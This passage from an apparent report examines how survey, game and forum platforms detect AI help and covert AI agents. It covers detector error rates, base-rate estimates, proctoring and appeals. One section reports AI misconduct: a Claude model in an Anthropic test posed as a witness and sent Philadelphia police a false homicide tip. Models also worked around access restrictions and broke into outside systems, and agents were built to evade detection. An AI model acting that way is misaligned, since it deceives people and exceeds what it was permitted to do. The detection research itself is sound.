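The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the differences within Prolific could be. Finding four suspected people out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used AI. Someone who writes in a word processor and pastes every answer would look suspicious, while someone who retypes a chatbot's answer would not. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants in the standard survey had closely related network addresses, so some of them may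 not have been separate people.

Xu and Malkin found no sign of browser agents among their participants. They collected the responses in July and August 2025, when such agents weren't widely available, so the result is weak evidence about surveys today.

When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of the participants suspected of using AI called it a sphere or spherical, while most of the others said it was round or a circle. Sixteen of the 46 suspected participants wanted to have dinner with a scientist, compared with only one of the other participants. These patterns can help detect AI use across a group of responses, but an individual may say "sphere" without having used AI.

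In the suspected group, 67.4% correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots easily answered, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, an ordinary comprehension check can still catch some assisted people, even though Westwood's agent passed nearly all the attention checks it was given.

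Direct observation of Prolific workers gives much less cause for alarm. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it contributed to only 1% of all submissions.

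The difference between 68% and 1% shows why "AI user" is a poor label for an account. Excluding everyone who had ever taken help would remove two thirds of these workers, and most of the work lost would be work they had done themselves. Even in assisted submissions the help was often brief, with 40% involving only one exchange with ChatGPT.

The top 5% of workers, 21 people, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms combine evidence about each worker across many studies rather than judge anyone on one suspicious answer. This helps only if the platform can detect the pattern without seeing workers' chats.

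The 1% figure could be too low for Prolific as a whole because it excludes help from other AI services, which about three quarters of the workers also used. It could also be too high, because it excludes people who rarely or never use ChatGPT. The workers had volunteered their chat histories, and a model classified which chats had contributed to an answer. Its classifications agreed well, but not perfectly, with those of human annotators.

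Existing controls had little effect on AI help when it occurred. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. In 60 cases, the worker's chat contained instructions that prohibited AI, and the worker was paid every time. Prolific's optional AI detector covers only written answers, but about half of the assisted submissions used AI for a choice, a rating or another fixed answer.

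### AI-text detectors on mixed writing

AI-text detectors look for machine-written prose, for example by measuring how predictable each word is to a language model. They do worse when an AI has only reworded what a person wrote. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested six research detectors on answers from three surveys that predate modern chatbots, so the original answers were certainly human. They had models reword some answers and write others from scratch, and had agents imitate individual respondents throughout a survey.

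The table shows the best detector's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column averages the best results under four sets of instructions given to the agents.

| Survey | Person's answer, reworded by AI | Answer written by AI | Agent imitating a respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Social media use | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Mental health in the technology industry | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

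A moderator would probably get worse results than those in the table, because no single detector was best throughout and she wouldn't know in advance which to choose. One of the six, RADAR, scored 0.29 on reworded answers from the PhD students, which means it usually rated the human answer as more machine-like. The results cover short survey answers, so they may not apply to long forum posts or essays, and they don't include commercial products.

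AUROC doesn't show how many people a detector would wrongly accuse at a given setting, and the researchers report those error rates only for the agents. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best existing detectors caught 4.5% of agents on average. The researchers' own method, which looks for patterns across a respondent's answers, such as unusually uniform length, caught 15.5%. If 1% of respondents were agents, only about 14% of the respondents this method flagged would be agents. The method is also unlikely to help with answers that AI has reworded, since rewording largely preserves the length and content of what the person wrote.

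Human readers aren't a reliable substitute. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study independently judged whether each participant had used AI. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also triggered the copy-and-paste rule or admitted using AI. But they accepted 11 people those checks had flagged, and nobody knows which judgments were right.

Writing style may become less useful for detecting AI as people's writing changes. The Max Planck researchers cite evidence that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT launched, and they expect some people to start avoiding phrases that sound like AI. Honest writers might then rewrite good sentences to avoid being accused of using AI.

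Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not show a moderator what the person had contributed. A member who writes a clumsy argument and has a chatbot improve the English may produce the same prose as one who asks the chatbot for an argument. Wikipedia lets editors use a model to refine their own text, so its rules would allow only the first use.

### Supervise, change the task, require disclosure or allow the help

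A finished move or answer often contains too little evidence to show whether a person used AI, so a platform may do better to change the conditions in which people play or answer.

| Remedy | What it can achieve | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise the setting | Shows some of what happens away from the game or form | Intrusive, and the cameras don't see everything | Prize events and exams |
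| Change the task | Makes help slower or less useful | Can reduce quality or exclude honest people | Surveys and interviews |
| Require disclosure | Lets readers and researchers judge the help | Depends on honesty | Forums, freelance work, research |
| Allow the help | Ends disputes about small amounts of it | Gives covert agents an excuse | Anywhere that mainly values the result |

Chess.com supervises players in its prize events with its Proctor software. The software gives the company two camera views of each player, microphone audio, a view of the desktop and a list of the programs in use (*Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*). Proctor became mandatory for all participants in September 2025. The requirement covers over 400 players in each Titled Tuesday and over 100 in each Freestyle Friday, according to Rozovsky's *Fair Play Update* (2025).

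The company reports significantly fewer cases of engine cheating in prize events since then. In November 2025 it closed the accounts of 16 titled players, all but a couple of whom had cheated in ordinary games rather than prize events (*Fair Play Update* (2025)). Supervision probably deters people, since a player who wants to use an engine now has to hide it from cameras as well as statistical checks. But the company hasn't given comparable counts for the months before and after the change, and fewer detected cases could also mean that the remaining cheaters are more careful.

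Supervising everyone would be disproportionate. Chess.com's *State of Chess* reports more than 23 million games between people on one day in February 2026, and few people would accept two cameras in their bedroom for a casual game. Xu and Malkin describe screen recording in surveys as a last resort for similar reasons. People with a sensitive job, a shared room or an old phone may also be unable to take part.

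Changing the task is less intrusive but can backfire. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI help fell, but 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% arrived without keystroke data, which suggests those participants had tampered with the script. The Max Planck researchers suggest spoken answers or live sessions, which make it harder to use a chatbot unnoticed but have the drawbacks of other live tests.

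Shorter time limits in games give players less opportunity to consult an engine, but they also change the skill that the game measures. Chess.com has considered making new accounts play mainly against other new accounts. Established players would then meet fewer of the accounts that the company closes within two weeks, though this wouldn't stop anyone from cheating.

It is easy to ask people whether they used AI, but they often don't disclose it. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, although other checks flagged five of them and the survey promised that the answer wouldn't affect pay. When Sehgal and colleagues asked workers directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI on a Prolific study. Their other survey, which concealed each person's answer, gave a figure of 14.2%. Both figures are far below the 68% in the chat histories, although those came from regular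 ChatGPT users. Concealing the answers made little difference, so some people may have forgotten using AI once among hundreds of studies, or may not have counted it as help.

AI agents were more forthcoming about using AI. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity attempt the survey 270 times. Google's Gemini refused every time. The other two completed it 63 times in total and disclosed using AI in 61 of those, even though some had instructions to avoid detection. A disclosure question may therefore work better on some commercial agents than on people who take help from a chatbot, unless someone has instructed the agent to lie.

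Allowing AI help makes most sense when readers or customers care about the result. A software buyer may not mind who wrote each line if the program works and someone will fix its bugs. Even in chess, the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players consult engines in games that last for months, and players there don't assume that their opponents' moves are unaided.

A forum that allows AI rewording spares its moderators many arguments about style and makes it easier for people to take part in a second language. But AI-sounding prose then no longer counts against an account, so the operator of a covert agent can claim to have used a model only to tidy their English. Moderators would have to rely on other evidence, such as the account's history and its links to other accounts, to show that no person wrote the original text.

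## Measuring what gets through and acting on a suspicion

The number of agents a platform removes is a poor guide to how many remain, because a platform that removed 1,000 last month may have missed 50 others or 50,000.

### Correcting the flagged share

To estimate how many agents it has, a platform first needs its detector's error rates, which it can measure on visitors it already knows. It sends its own agents through the site and counts how many the detector flags, which gives the recall, *r*. It does the same with people whom staff have verified, preferably in person, which gives the false positive rate, *f*. If a share *b* of all accounts are agents, the detector should flag a share *q* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for *b* gives the estimated base rate:

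*b* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

A negative result means that false positives alone could explain all the flags.

The estimate is reliable only if the detector flags agents much more often than people. Prolific's test of its bot check also covered six other methods, and *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) gives both error rates for each. The last column shows how far the estimated base rate moves if the flagged share is off by one percentage point.

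| Method | Agents flagged | People flagged | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 1.1 points |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 1.1 points |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 1.4 points |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 5.6 points |
| Reverse shibboleths | 47% | 31% | 6.3 points |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% | 6.7 points |

The visual illusions would be a very poor basis for bans, since they flagged nearly a third of the people. They could still give a usable estimate of the base rate, because the formula subtracts the expected false positives. Attention checks work poorly for both purposes.

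### Two estimates for survey panels

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They checked a set of tests on three AI agents and on people they had verified in person, then used the tests on seven survey platforms. The verified people failed 2.4% of the time, while failure rates on the platforms ranged from 6% to 41%. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives rounded figures for three platforms: 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

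With a false positive rate of 2% and an assumed recall of 90%, the estimate for Prolific is (6 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or about 4.5%. The other columns change one assumption at a time.

| Platform | Failed the tests | Recall 90%, false positives 2% | Recall 90%, false positives 5% | Recall 60%, false positives 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6% | 4.5% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| CloudResearch | 10% | 9% | 6% | 14% |
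| Mechanical Turk | 40% | 43% | 41% | 66% |

The Prolific estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, and a rate of 6% would reduce it to zero. The rate among panel members could well be higher than 2%, because someone filling in a tenth survey on a phone is probably less careful than a volunteer who has come to meet a researcher. The estimate for Mechanical Turk hardly changes with a few more false positives but is sensitive to recall.

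A second study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer agents. Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms. Their main test looked for signs that software was operating the survey page, and they supplemented it with six behavioural measures. The main test flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. Groups averaged 400 respondents, so 1% is only four people. Because of chance, the share that the test would flag across a whole platform could be as high as about 2.5%.

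The flagged respondents on Mechanical Turk may not have been AI agents. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which is typical of old scripted bots. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that when the researchers ran three AI agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly all measures. However, the same pattern would appear if the test caught crude bots and missed capable agents.

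The evidence for the test comes from Prolific's earlier trial, in which the test correctly classified 125 agent surveys and 124 human ones. The agent surveys are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because five agents each took the survey 25 times and may have left the same traces every time. If the five were a random sample of the agents in use, catching all five would show only, with 95% confidence, that the test detects at least 55% of those agents.

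Prolific built one of the five agents to avoid detection, and Gordon compares it to the agent in Westwood's experiment. But it was probably less capable than Westwood's agent, which almost always passed attention checks. Prolific's agent was the only one of the five that often failed them.

Prolific also funded the study and made the detection tool. Two of the researchers work there and a third used to advise the company. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outside researchers can't verify it because the company hasn't given them access to the tool. Prolific uses the results commercially. In an open letter, *The AI agent debate in online research* (2026), its chief executive, Bradley, cites the study's finding that panels like his cost $8.26 per good respondent, compared with $74.43 on marketplace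 platforms. He also promises customers a refund of twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected.

### Why the estimates differ

Either study could be wrong about Prolific. If 4.5% of its respondents were agents, Gordon's test, which flagged 1%, must have missed about 78% of the agents. If Zhang's tests wrongly flagged about 5% of Prolific's members instead of 2%, the true share of agents would be about 1%. The second explanation requires a smaller error, so it seems more likely, though both could be partly true.

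People who use AI help could account for much of the difference. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an ordinary browser should pass a test that looks for automation software, but may fail one that looks for machine-like answers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero in which nearly a third of Prolific users said they had used AI to answer surveys. To explain the gap between 43% and 16% on Mechanical Turk, Zhang's tests would have to flag about 30% of real people. That share is high, but Xu and Malkin suspected that more than four fifths of the participants in their standard survey there had used AI help.

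Estimates of AI use in surveys also depend on how it is detected and whether submissions are filtered first. The Max Planck researchers report in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that up to 45% of submissions to some of their studies were evidently written with AI, and that classifiers, behavioural clues and self-reports give different estimates. Rothschild and colleagues object that when Westwood and a colleague estimated AI help in a later article, they gave no sign of having first applied the usual measures against it. An estimate made without those measures includes AI submissions they would have blocked, so it shows how many are attempted rather than how many get through.

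A blind test could answer Westwood's objection without making Prolific publish its tool. Quirk's (2026), which runs conferences for market researchers, has posted the design of such a contest. Attackers submit agents, and defenders submit detectors that classify responses from 500 verified people and 500 runs of each attacker's agent. Judges at MIT keep the list of which is which. If a detector wrongly flagged none of the 500 people, that would support a false positive rate below about 0.6%.

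The contest gives equal weight to recall and the false positive rate, although false positives matter much more on a platform where agents are rare.

### Supposed bots who were people abroad

Researchers have overestimated the number of bots in their data. In 2022 Webb and Tangney reported that fewer than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. The psychologist Justin Sulik objected that they had used unfiltered data, included people who never finished the questionnaire, and treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot (the Association for Psychological Science summarises the dispute). Treating failed checks as proof in effect assumes a false positive rate of zero, but people often fail them, especially in a long, boring survey that pays badly.

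Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues traced most of the bad answers to fraudulent users outside the United States in four studies over five years (*The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues, 2026).

In one test, respondents named pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which many Indians call a brinjal. Among respondents with a history of poor data, 96% gave the Indian names. They also made errors typical of people, such as guessing a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. Litman's team then invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English. The team also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

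In an earlier investigation, CloudResearch found that none of these people failed the usual bot tests, a CAPTCHA and a honeypot (a hidden question that only a program should answer). Moss and Litman found in *After the Bot Scare* that these people were hiding their location by connecting through server farms, and that blocking those connections restored good data. A detector that relied on network addresses might well have labelled them as bots.

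The picture test has its own errors. In *Anomalous responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, O'Brochta and Parikh found that 26% of the Indian workers they surveyed passed questions meant to detect foreign respondents. The questions might also wrongly flag an Indian living in Ohio. *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2020) describes respondents whose written answers looked suspicious but who did quite well on closed questions, including one that asked them to pick the name of an eggplant from a list. Two had submitted the same plagiarised answer at the same time, as if one person had the survey open in two windows.

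Litman's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before browser agents were widely available, so they are good evidence against the earlier alarm about bots but weak evidence of how many agents take surveys now. A video interview also can't rule out that the account owner let an agent complete the survey. Litman told the Association for Psychological Science that no AI agent yet moves a mouse like a person and that CloudResearch identifies agents with nearly perfect accuracy. But his company, like Prolific, has an interest in a low estimate. Westwood also says he has built an agent that imitates human mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors.

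### What a model's developer can see

Companies that run AI models have evidence that platforms lack. A forum receives only the finished comment, while the company may also have the instruction that produced it, the rejected drafts and the customer's other requests. The company can also connect accounts on different platforms if the same customer used its model to write for all of them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, released on October 8, 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One belonged to a Russian campaign in Latin America and the other to an Iranian campaign that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators wrote their prompts mainly in Russian and Persian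 and connected through VPNs. An editor who received one of the Iranian articles would have seen a polished English text and a plausible name.

The most revealing material was the internal reports that both groups used ChatGPT to draft about their work. The Russians' reports to their bosses gave details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). Analysis of typing or account records on a forum would not have uncovered those reports.

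But OpenAI saw only part of the operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian operators use its models to create campaign content. Employees in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, produced much of the published research themselves. The bans involved people using AI help rather than covert agents, so they don't help estimate how many agents post on any platform. A developer also can't see how people use a competitor's model or one they run on their own computers.

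On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting by itself in an automated test at Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote as a witness who recalled seeing someone near the scene. The model had instructions to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

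The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the police didn't know an AI had written it until Anthropic told them on October 7 (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Anthropic could identify the model, the instruction and the purpose of the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that worked around access restrictions and exploited a software flaw. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

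Anthropic had the records from the start, yet almost twelve weeks passed before it notified the police. Finding one bad action among so many records is itself a detection problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of more serious incidents, in which models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed a relevant set. It then scanned roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The larger search found no further cases of similar severity. These records came from the company's own tests and training. Searching customers' conversations on that scale would raise much greater privacy concerns.

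A platform with a serious case could ask a developer whether its model produced certain posts. The platform would have to share information about its users, and a "no" would rule out only that developer's models.

### From a flag to a removal

The chance that a flagged person is an agent also depends on the estimated base rate. If Zhang's tests have 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, a Prolific member who fails them has a 68% chance of being an agent. If the false positive rate is 5%, the chance is only 18%. A platform that doesn't know which figure is right should begin with steps it can reverse.

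The table follows an account on the platform from earlier examples, where 1% of accounts are agents and a flagged account has a 49% chance of being one. It assumes that a review of account records finds signs of automation for 60% of agents and 5% of people, independently of the flag. As in the Reddit example, 98% of people and 50% of agents pass a later passkey check.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the account is an agent | Suitable response |
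|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the account | 49% | Review its records |
| The records also look automated | 92% | Limit its reach or hold payouts, then ask for a check |
| Its owner then passes the check | 85% | Keep the limits and investigate who makes the decisions |
| Its owner instead fails the check | Over 99% | Remove the account, with a right of appeal |

The reviewer should look at evidence the detector didn't use, such as account history or links to other accounts. She also shouldn't know which accounts were flagged, since that could influence her judgment. A moderator could give her a mixture of flagged and ordinary accounts. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers flagged survey participants who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answers, then manually compared the keystrokes with the final answer in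 every case. That comparison could clear someone whose browser had filled in a word, but it relied on the same keystroke recording as the flag.

**Limiting reach or payouts.** During a review, a forum can leave the account's votes out of its rankings, a game can move it to unranked matches, and a shop can delay an order. The Philadelphia website prevented harm this way without anyone knowing that the sender was an AI. Limits should expire after a few days unless a reviewer renews them, because a busy platform may forget the case. A week's delay matters little to someone owed $1.50 for a survey, but a courier may need the money for rent. Platforms sometimes hide the limits so that operators don't learn how they were detected, but people can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

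**A further check** should address whatever is still in doubt. If the doubt is about who chose the moves, for example, a supervised game is more useful than a passkey or a personhood credential. In the table, passing the passkey check lowers the chance that the account is an agent only from 92% to 85%, so a pass shouldn't automatically clear the account. Repeating the check would add almost nothing.

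How certain a platform needs to be before removing an account depends on how much harm it would do by removing the account wrongly or by wrongly leaving it in place. The removal notice should name the rule that the account broke and describe the evidence in general terms. "You controlled twelve accounts in a vote limited to one" is easier to contest than "you are a bot", and it still justifies removal if a person operated all twelve. The platform should also undo what the account did where it can, by recounting votes or refunding opponents. A survey researcher can report results with and without the suspected responses, so readers can see whether excluding them changed the conclusion.

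**Appeals.** Someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal, with access to all the evidence. Appellants need more than one way to make their case, such as showing earlier drafts, discussing their past posts or completing a supervised session. As with Chess.com's appeals, a low success rate doesn't show that the removals were right, so the platform should also re-examine a random sample of removals. If it finds ten mistakes among 200, about 5% of its removals are probably wrong, with a plausible range of 2% to 9%.

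To track detection errors, the platform should record which signal raised the suspicion in each case, what the reviewer decided and whether an appeal changed the result. It should count AI-assisted people separately from covert agents, or a rise in chatbot use will look like a rise in covert agents. The platform may also learn from the log that its detector wrongly flags people more often if they use screen readers or write in a second language.

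Reviewing only flagged accounts won't show which agents the detector missed, so reviewers also need to examine a random sample of the accounts it passed. Even if they find no agents among 500 of these, 0.6% of passed accounts could still be agents, or about 6,000 on a platform with a million accounts. Reviewers miss agents too, and the platform can measure how often by hiding some of its own agents in the sample. The platform should repeat these tests whenever a major new model or browser agent comes out, because the recall it measured on older agents may no longer apply.
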